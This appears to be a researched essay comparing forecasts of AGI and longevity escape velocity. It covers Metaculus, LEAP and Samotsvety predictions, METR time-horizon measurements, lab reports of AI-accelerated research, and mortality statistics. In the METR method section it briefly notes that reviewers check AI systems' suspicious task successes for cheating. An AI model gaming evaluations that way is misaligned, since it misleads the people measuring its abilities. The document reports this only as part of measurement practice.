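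Other revisions had more to do with the criteria than with the general pace of AI. One forecaster had doubted that anyone would build a single system for both language and video games, because researchers might never be interested in combining them. After DeepMind released Gato, which did both, in May 2022, the forecaster moved their forecast from 2034 to 2026.

The weak median has also moved later. It was 24 months away in December 2024, 22 in July 2025 and 24 that October. This need not be a mistake, because someone who gives an event a 29% chance of happening each year will put its median date two years away, and will do the same a year later if the event hasn't happened.

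### From weak AGI to superintelligence

Metaculus also has a question on how long superintelligence will take to follow weak AGI. In the latest figures, 357 forecasters gave a median of 28 months, with quartiles of about eight months and almost ten years. A fourteen-year gap would therefore be in the slowest quarter of the forecast, even though the forecast counts from weak AGI, which is much easier to reach than full AGI. In July 2025, Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) showed a 12% chance of more than fifty years.

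These forecasts have not always been consistent. At one point the general median was 2038, the weak median was eleven years earlier, and the median wait from weak AGI to superintelligence was about ten months. Together, these medians implied that a superintelligence would exist for about a decade before any machine could meet the general criteria, including the model car test. Commenters on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* pointed out a similar contradiction. In response to the suggestion that the criteria simply differed, they said that a superintelligence should be able to pass the easier tests.

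The latest medians are closer to consistent. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the date for general AI. But the median of a sum usually differs from the sum of the medians. The forecasts for both waits are skewed towards long delays, which probably pushes the combined median past January 2030, so the medians may no longer contradict each other.

Far fewer people have forecast what would follow AGI. Only 35 forecast world economic growth five years afterwards, and their median was 7.4% a year. At that rate output would take almost ten years to double, which is fast by historical standards but far short of a singularity. Another 85 gave a 4.5% chance that somebody would have uploaded a human mind by then. Half a dozen new forecasters could noticeably change the growth figure.

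### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute recruits its forecasters instead of relying on volunteers who come to a website. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in earlier geopolitical tournaments. The early waves had about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

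The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts, made between 20 April and 11 May 2026, of when AGI will arrive. To count, a system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

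The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year under the same assumption was 2047.

News reports could easily shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", which is wrong. Take one forecaster who gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a conditional median of 2050. Her actual chance of AGI by 2050 is

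0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

Her unconditional median is the year by which the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so if she also shares the experts' upper quartile of 2065, her unconditional median is about 2057. Her chance of AGI by 2039 is 20%. This calculation is exact only for one person, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

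This forecaster would give AGI slightly less than a 20% chance of arriving by 2037, while the latest Metaculus curve puts the chance at about 75%. Much of the difference probably comes from the definitions, since a system could pass four tests long before it outperformed the best tenth of lawyers, accountants and engineers. Metaculus users also choose to forecast on AI, so they may be more impressed by it than the average expert. LEAP's date is for when its panel agrees that such a system exists, which could be years after the system is built. The Cybernews poll found that researchers already disagree about whether AGI exists.

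LEAP's closest equivalent to a singularity forecast is a question about AI's impact by 2040. On average, the experts gave an 11% chance that this impact would be comparable to the rise of humans, and the superforecasters gave 8.5%. Both groups had raised their overall estimates of AI's impact since summer 2025.

### Samotsvety's 2041

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with an excellent record. Samotsvety (2023) met on 21 January 2023, at Epoch AI's request, to forecast when a machine would pass an adversarial Turing test against a human in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts. Its published date of 2041 often passes for a group median, but it is the mean of eight people's 50% years:

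2034, 2035, 2037, 2037, 2039, 2039, 2050 and 2060.

The median of these eight answers is 2038, and two of them are 2037. Epoch AI listed the group's median as 2043. The answers support three dates, depending on how one combines them, and the two latest answers account for most of the difference between their mean and median.

On average, the group put the chance of AGI at 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Two forecasters gave no year by which AGI was 90% likely, because they thought some catastrophe might prevent it from ever arriving. The group noted that its 2030 figure depended a good deal on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan.

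Samotsvety told its members to interpret the definition in spirit, so that a machine that had long been economically valuable would not fail because an odd habit gave it away. This avoids some of the problems with Metaculus's criteria, but each forecaster has to decide what the spirit is, so two people could give the same date for different events.

### How far short-term skill goes

The main reason to take these groups seriously is their record on questions that resolve soon. Metaculus forecasters have collectively done well on near-term political and economic events, and regular feedback gives them a chance to improve. Samotsvety's record is also good, but most of it comes from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within twelve months. Forecasters may need to look twenty times as far ahead to predict AGI, which has never happened before.

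Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that there are no resolved AGI forecasts to check calibration against. Nobody can tell whether events that these forecasters put at 50% by a date decades away happen half the time, and the forecasters cannot yet learn from their errors on such distant dates. Sarma and colleagues recommend using the dates to choose which scenarios to prepare for, not as point estimates to plan around.

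The incentives for accuracy are weak too. Metaculus's general question closes on 24 December 2199, so a user who forecasts AGI for 2090 is unlikely to be alive when the site awards the points. The organisers of the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, tried to solve this by rewarding people on long-run questions for predicting other forecasters' answers. That gives participants a reason to think hard now, but it also rewards them for sharing each other's mistakes. LEAP's test of majority agreement has a similar weakness, but also a similar advantage, because the organisers can score it without settling what AGI is.

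Good forecasters have misjudged AI progress even over short periods. LEAP's participants predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from the 1.5 hours that AI had reached when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the progress the experts had expected by December had already happened. This is a reason to doubt that skill in forecasting geopolitics carries over to AI, though one result cannot show that the experts' date of 2050 is too late.

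Metaculus's weak question may provide better feedback soon. Its forecasters gave a 75% chance that a system would qualify by November 2029. If none has by then, that will be mild evidence that they were too optimistic, unless the only reason is that nobody tested a leading AI system on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

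## Measured progress in AI systems

In May 2026, a time horizon measured by METR overtook the forecasts of LEAP's experts. A time horizon is the length of the longest task, in skilled human time, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. The latest is about a working week, and the horizon has been doubling roughly every four months. If that continued, AI systems would complete tasks of a working year in 2028, long before 2037. Estimates based on records of real work inside AI companies give later dates, some well after 2037.

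### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and describes the later procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and computer security to attempt each task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people finish in one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead.
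2. An AI system attempts each task six times. Software marks the results, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time.
4. It reads off the human times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is logistic, and one way to write it is

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Taking the first figure as exactly 16 hours, b is about 0.85, and the chance of success would reach 99% only on tasks of about four minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons because they would require many more short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

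A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a system works alone, since AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A system with that horizon does not have an even chance of success on every 16-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

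### From minutes to a working week

| System | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

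The first four values are from the revised measurements METR (2026) published in January, before it corrected a mistake that affected recent models. The January revision changed some horizons substantially; GPT-5's had been 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks.

The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January revision gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period and 89 days since 2024. In the newest figures, from METR's November update, the doubling time was 3.6 months, according to a report by The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

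The recent values are much less certain than the early ones. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the tests contain few very long tasks, and that METR often has to guess how long people would need for them. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) called its tasks "nearly saturated", meaning that the best systems could already do most of them. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR added longer tasks for its November update, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

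Even with this uncertainty, forecasters have been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance of exceeding about 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra had reached roughly 40 hours by the autumn.

Some doublings of task length may be harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling adds the same difficulty. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The gains between GPT-4 and early 2025 are therefore less impressive than they look. This objection does not apply to the later gains, which are all above 30 minutes.

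### Extending the trend

This calculation uses the same method as the one for computing power and the brain, with task length in place of calculations per second. From 40 hours in September 2026, task length would have to double 2.1 times to reach a working month of 167 hours and 5.6 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Tasks of a working month | Tasks of a working year |
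|---|---|---|
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | November 2027 | December 2029 |

An error in the starting point would not change these dates much, and it matters less than what the calculation leaves out. The whole interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, which take 15 months on the faster trend and 25 on the slower.

The dates hold only if a 50% success rate is enough. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon, a difference of 2.4 doublings, so 80% success would come about nine to seventeen months later. On the curve above, 99% success would come two and a half to four and a half years after the 50% date.

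METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that software cannot score. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. The November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful attempts. That is difficult when nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded, such as when choosing a research direction. Epoch AI likewise found that the acceleration it measured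 was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

METR's main tests contain no physical work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and finds similar exponential trends at very different levels. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some field is a thousandth of its horizon in software, that field is ten doublings behind, or three to six years. Any of these trends could slow if companies stopped increasing their spending on computing power.

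### Records from inside the laboratories

AI companies have begun to publish success rates on their own research work. These figures cover real tasks, but they are self-reported, and outsiders cannot check most of them.

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Staff said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months or, in answer to a separate question, 40% of its members.

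People still supplied most of the important ideas. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same figures, staff who refine models after their initial training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Some staff who work on initial training said they had developed solutions together with an agent. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the agents improved, which would affect the success rates.

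In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that these records show the usual charts are badly misleading. He puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The 80% horizons that forecasters infer from general capability scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

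OpenAI's percentages seem to support him at 80% reliability but not at 50%. One can draw a curve like METR's through each month's two success rates by placing them at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The length at which it crosses 80% barely rises, from about 13 minutes to 16. These figures are rough, because each curve rests on only two points and the 80% crossings are far outside the data. They suggest that the agents became much better at long tasks while still failing at many short ones.

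The choice between these measurements largely decides what current systems imply about 2037. Suppose that a useful automated researcher must succeed at 80% of real tasks that take a working year. Starting from Naam's 16 minutes in October 2026, that is about 13 doublings away:

| Doubling time | Date reached |
|---|---|
| 4 months | Early 2031 |
| 7 months | Spring 2034 |
| 10 months | Mid-2037 |
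| 19 months (the rough 80% curves) | 2047 |

Such a system might still not be an AGI, because it could be poor at work outside AI research.

The strongest evidence for an earlier date comes from Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In their report of 5 November, quoted at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They judged that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. They saw no significant bottleneck likely to stop further progress within twelve months. In September, Anthropic's system card for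 Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report on the model, had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, short of a clear doubling.

METR's estimate is more independent than a company's own claim, but it depends on Anthropic's data and on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic could remove anything from the public report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the material could have helped competitors. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

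There are also other explanations for the acceleration. Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also reports an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the gain. OpenAI's internal figures show a smaller change. On its version of the index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 a year since late 2024. The ratio is about 1.2, well short of a doubling, although the comparison is loose because the periods overlap.

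### How the AI Futures Project sets its dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, converts measurements like these into dates for three milestones:

- *Automated Coder:* an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- *Superhuman AI Researcher:* a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
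- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI:* AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the nearest of the three to AGI, though it is more demanding.

The AI Futures Project first forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizon. In its August 2026 update, it called this method weak because nobody knows how long a horizon such a system would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It added a method based on AI companies' revenue and another, which it prefers, based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

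The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028. If uplift were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the date would be spring 2030. With the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's employees reported for themselves and a doubling time of 3.5 months, it would be mid-2027.

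All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. But the forecasters chose the inputs by judgement and acknowledge they may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements.

The group's forecast dates became much earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By 10 November, he and his colleagues thought the more advanced Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI arriving before 2028.

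The revision depends heavily on one number. If progress is 1.9 times its former rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They then tried several ways of dating the Superhuman AI Researcher:

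| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent growth in AI's research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

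Most of these methods depend on figures from Anthropic or METR's study of it, so they are less independent than they look. Someone who doubts the report on Anthropic has little reason to prefer the November dates to those from August. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors and had no firm explanation for why their earlier model had failed.

thezvi also accepts the report but draws a weaker conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome rather than only a possibility. He would still be surprised if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down.

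### Pauses and calls to slow down

The AI Futures Project makes the same assumption. Since August the group has forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible, and its November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The dates are therefore conditional, and a government or company could make them wrong by acting on the forecasts.

Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, called for a pause until researchers are much better at controlling and securing AI systems. In *AI #197*, thezvi describes a second essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", which sets out what he thinks AI legislation should include. OpenAI has suggested tracking how well its models predict text before further training,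 as one measure that could help companies control the pace of development.

The effect of a pause on these dates would depend on how much it slowed progress. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, AI will complete year-long tasks with a 50% success rate by July 2028. A complete one-year halt would delay that to July 2029, and halving the pace from September 2026 would delay it to mid-2030. A delay to mid-2037 would require a doubling time of about 23 months, roughly a sixth of the current pace. A pause that covered only the training of the largest models would probably delay progress by less than its own length, because factories would keep making chips and researchers could still test ideas on smaller systems.

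## Evidence on ending death from ageing

Researchers may have to wait decades to learn how much a treatment lengthens human life, whereas METR can test a new AI system within weeks of its release. Forecasts of longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, therefore rely on indirect evidence from death statistics, animal experiments and short human trials. No treatment has yet stopped ageing in people, and the best-known forecasts have moved to later dates.

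### The dates and how they moved

Most of the forecasts that give a date come from Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, a theorist of ageing who now runs mouse experiments at the LEV Foundation.

| Forecaster | Year made | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2001 | Medicine adds more than a year of life each year | By 2011 |
| De Grey | 2004 | Rejuvenation milestone in mice, if funded | By 2014 |
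| De Grey | 2004 | Effective rejuvenation treatments for people | Probably 2029 or later, perhaps 2104 |
| Kurzweil | 2018 | Escape velocity | 2028–2030 |
| De Grey | 2021 | Escape velocity | 50% by 2036 |
| Kurzweil | 2024 | Escape velocity | 2029, 2030, or between 2029 and 2035 |
| De Grey | 2024 | First treatments that add a few decades of healthy life | 2036–2039 |
| De Grey | 2025 | Rejuvenation milestone in mice, if funded | By 2028 |
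| De Grey | 2025 | Escape velocity | Late 2030s |
| George Church, geneticist | 2025 | Escape velocity | Perhaps 2050 |
| Kurzweil | 2026 | Escape velocity | 2032 |

In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year "within ten years", but this did not happen. His three dates from 2024 come from a March interview, his book of that year and a June radio interview. Τα Νέα's *Κορυφαίος μελλοντολόγος προβλέπει* (2026), a Greek news article, reports the March interview. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) describes the book, and the radio interview is Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). The latest, 2032, appears in The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?*.

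Kurzweil's estimates of how fast life expectancy is rising are a bigger problem for his forecast than the changes of date. In 2001 he said it was rising by almost half a year every year, but in the 2024 radio interview he said four months. His forecast depends on this annual gain growing exponentially, but by his own estimates it shrank over those 23 years. For the forecast to hold, the gain would have to triple between 2024 and 2032.

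He expects the acceleration to come from simulated biology, and cites the COVID-19 vaccine, whose makers designed it in two days and had it ready in ten months. But nearly all of those ten months went on work other than design. The trials could also finish quickly because people catch COVID-19 within weeks, whereas ageing takes decades to kill.

De Grey's dates for people have moved less than his date for mice, which has gone from 2014 to 2028. Both mouse forecasts assumed funding, perhaps $100 million a year for the first, so it is hard to judge either wrong unless the money arrives. In Fight Aging!'s *The Actuarial Press Interviews Aubrey de Grey*, he gave even odds of escape velocity within 20 to 25 years but added that "nobody has the faintest idea how long it's going to take".

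Laboratory scientists have also been too optimistic. *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (Friend, 2025) describes predictions that two of them, Simon Melov and Gordon Lithgow, wrote on a bar napkin in the 1990s, after other researchers had doubled a worm's lifespan by changing one gene. Lithgow thought mammals' lifespans would double within five years, and Melov thought they would more than double. Melov now says that the five-to-ten-year horizon for huge breakthroughs "has never gotten any closer".

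### The arithmetic of escape velocity

An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years of age, a rise of about 9% a year (2^(1/8) ≈ 1.09). To keep a person's risk constant, medicine must cut the risk at every age by about 8.3% each year (1 − 1/1.09). *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) assumed a slightly steeper rise with age and put the required annual cut at about 10%.

If an 8.3% cut in death rates gives people of 61 the same risk of death that people of 60 had a year before, a 2% cut offsets a little under three months of ageing. Life expectancy that rises by three months a year is therefore rising at a quarter of escape velocity.

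A 60-year-old American man can expect to live another 21.79 years and a 61-year-old another 21.04, according to life tables cited in 24 Канал's Ukrainian news report *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо*. Remaining life expectancy falls by nine months rather than twelve because a man who reaches 61 has survived a year in which some men his age died. The two figures imply that a 60-year-old man has about a 1.2% risk of dying within a year.

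These life tables apply one year's death rates to the whole of a person's future, so they don't account for further medical progress. The next table starts with the 1.2% risk and doubles it every eight years of age. To account for medical progress, it also reduces death rates at all ages by a fixed percentage each year for as long as the man lives.

| Annual fall in death rates | Mean further life at 60 |
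|---|---|
| None | 21 years |
| 2% | 24 years |
| 4% | 29 years |
| 6% | 39 years |
| 8.3% (escape velocity) | 86 years |

Most of the benefit comes from increases near the threshold. Raising the pace of medical progress from 2% to 6% a year would give the man another 15 years, and raising it from 6% to 8.3% would give him 47 more.

Escape velocity alone would not make him live for thousands of years, because his risk of death would stay at 1.2% a year, which gives a mean of only about 85 further years (1/0.012). A mean of 2,000 further years requires a constant risk of 0.5 deaths per 1,000 people a year (1/0.0005), about that of a young adult in one of the safer rich countries. Even then, a tenth of people would be dead within 210 years and half within 1,390. To reach that level, the man's risk would have to halve four and a half times, equivalent to making him about 36 years younger. Treatments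 would therefore have to reverse much of his ageing as well as keep up with it.

If death rates fell by 10% a year, his yearly risk of dying would halve about every 37 years as he got older. The sum of these risks over all future years would be finite, so the formula would give him a 54% chance of never dying. The formula stops applying at this point, as Roodman's economic model does when it predicts infinite output. Progress against ageing would not eliminate deaths from accidents and violence, so the risk of dying could not keep falling towards zero.

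De Grey concluded from the same arithmetic that if death rates fell by 10% a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. People slightly too old when the treatments arrived would spend years in frail health, with a high risk of death at any time, while those slightly younger would never become frail. The younger person would reach 1,000 only if research kept lowering death rates at that pace for centuries.

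### De Grey's case for repair

De Grey argues that the body's ordinary chemistry causes damage as a side effect, and that the damage leads to disease once enough has built up. In 2004, most researchers who wanted to extend life hoped to slow the build-up, for example with drugs that imitate the effects of eating less. De Grey proposed repairing the damage instead and leaving the chemistry alone. His programme, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), sorts the damage into seven categories and proposes treatments for each.

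If repair works, it can help people who are already old, whereas slowing the build-up of damage does little about what has already built up. Doctors can also repeat the treatment and improve it each time.

The first treatments could leave a lot of damage unrepaired. De Grey supposed that they would add 30% to healthy lifespan, or about 20 years. A woman treated at 60 would have the health of a younger person while researchers spent two decades learning to repair the remaining damage. If the second generation of treatments added another 30%, she would have time to wait for the third. On this argument, researchers never need to find a complete cure, but they must deliver each improvement before the benefit of the last one runs out. If the second generation took 30 years instead of 20, many of the first patients would die before it arrived.

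Eric Verdin, who heads the Buck Institute for Research on Aging, thinks the work will slow down in this way. He told Friend that the biological problems "get exponentially harder as you go deeper". This resembles Thorstad's argument that good ideas become harder to find. The objection is serious because researchers will presumably learn to repair the easiest kinds of damage first, leaving the hardest for when patients are oldest.

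The repairs may also interfere with one another. Removing old cells that have stopped dividing seems helpful because they cause inflammation, but the mechanism that stops cells from dividing also blocks tumours. Friend reports that treatments for one feature of ageing often make others worse.

Biologists also disagree about whether damage is the main cause of ageing. One influential list names twelve hallmarks of ageing but does not establish whether they come from one underlying process or several. The oncologist Mikhail Blagosklonny rejected the damage theory and held that ageing comes mainly from growth processes that keep running after the body has finished developing (*Mikhail ‘Misha’ Blagosklonny’s enduring legacy in geroscience*). If he was right, a drug that turns those processes down might do more than any repair, though it would resemble the approach that de Grey thinks has little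 room for improvement.

De Grey has been encouraged by results in mice. In Freethink's *Aubrey de Grey*, he said that repairing a single type of damage had lengthened their lives, apparently by making it easier for the body to deal with the rest. But the summary of his 2026 talk, in Lifeboat Foundation's *Aubrey de Grey — How close are we to robust mouse rejuvenation*, reports an "absence of progress" in overall life extension, "even in mice". He explains that solving separate problems should not be expected to show much effect until enough of them are solved. His explanation is reasonable, but it means that 25 years of work have not yet tested his central claim.

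### What death statistics show

Demographers can measure how far current medicine is from escape velocity. In 2024 S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, and his colleagues published *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*. The study covered death rates from 1990 to 2019 in eight countries with very long-lived populations, as well as in Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy in the eight countries and Hong Kong rose by an average of 6.5 years, or about 2.7 months a year, and the gains slowed in most places. Survival to 100 is unlikely to exceed 15% for women and 5% for men, according to the summary in sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*.

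Twentieth-century medicine saved many children and young adults, who each gained decades of life. Most deaths in rich countries now happen in old age, when a person saved from one disease often dies of another soon afterwards. Halving the death rate at every age would add only about eight years to life expectancy, because the risk of dying doubles with about every eight years of age. To add 30 years, death rates would have to fall to about a thirteenth of today's. Olshansky therefore thinks that radical life extension this century is implausible unless scientists can slow ageing itself, and in November 2026 he called longevity escape velocity "voodoo demography".

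The slowdown may not be a sign that people are reaching a biological limit. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, studied 450 regions of western Europe from 1992 to 2019. The table gives the annual gains in life expectancy, in days:

| | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, average of all regions | 101 | 100 | 65 |
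| Men, highest life expectancy in any region | 64 | 85 | 96 |
| Women, average of all regions | 72 | 68 | 40 |
| Women, highest life expectancy in any region | 56 | 45 | 48 |

The average gains slowed sharply, but the highest life expectancy kept rising, and for men it rose faster than before. Bonnet and colleagues also found that the slowdown was closely linked to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which became more common in large parts of Germany and France. Those ages are far below the maximum human lifespan, so a biological limit is unlikely to explain these deaths.

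These findings give Kurzweil little support. The highest figure in the table, 101 days a year, is little more than a quarter of escape velocity, and the average for women in the 2010s was a ninth. In 2024 he claimed four months a year, which is higher than any figure in the table.

Advocates of life extension reply that past trends are weak evidence about treatments nobody has used yet. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* argues that medicine has so far treated the diseases of old age without addressing their causes, and that deliberately targeting ageing should do better. An interview in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits for now* says more cautiously that historical data cannot show whether new technology could break the present "glass mortality floor".

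Olshansky made an exception for treatments that slow ageing, so his conclusion allows for this. The two sides mostly disagree about how likely such treatments are, which death statistics can't settle. The statistics do show that steady progress in existing medicine would not reach escape velocity by 2037 or 2051. Reaching it by then would require a new and much more effective kind of treatment.

Escape velocity is also defined by years of life, whether healthy or not. American men gained 4.5 years of life expectancy between 1990 and 2016, and women 2.4. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* reports that about a quarter of the men's gain and a third of the women's were years in poor health.

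### Experiments on animals

Mice usually live only two or three years, so researchers can follow them for their whole lives. The best evidence for a drug comes from the Interventions Testing Program, an American project that gives candidate compounds to genetically diverse mice so that the results do not depend on one inbred strain. In 2009 it found that rapamycin lengthened the mice's lives even when treatment began late. Rapamycin inhibits mTOR, a protein that promotes growth. Blagosklonny had proposed rapamycin as a longevity drug in 2006.

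The experiment shows that a drug can delay death in a mammal that is already old, but not how much longer people would live. There are at least two ways to scale the result to people. Suppose a mouse would normally live two years and a drug extended its life by 20%, or about five months. A person who would otherwise live to 80 would gain 16 years if the percentage were the same, but five months if the absolute gain were the same. De Grey expects something close to the smaller figure from drugs that imitate calorie restriction. He argues that short-lived and long-lived animals have evolved to postpone ageing by a similar amount of time when food is scarce.

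Mice also age differently from people. According to Friend, mice do not have heart attacks or get Alzheimer's disease, and their muscles waste suddenly rather than gradually. More than 80% of treatments tested in animals fail in people.

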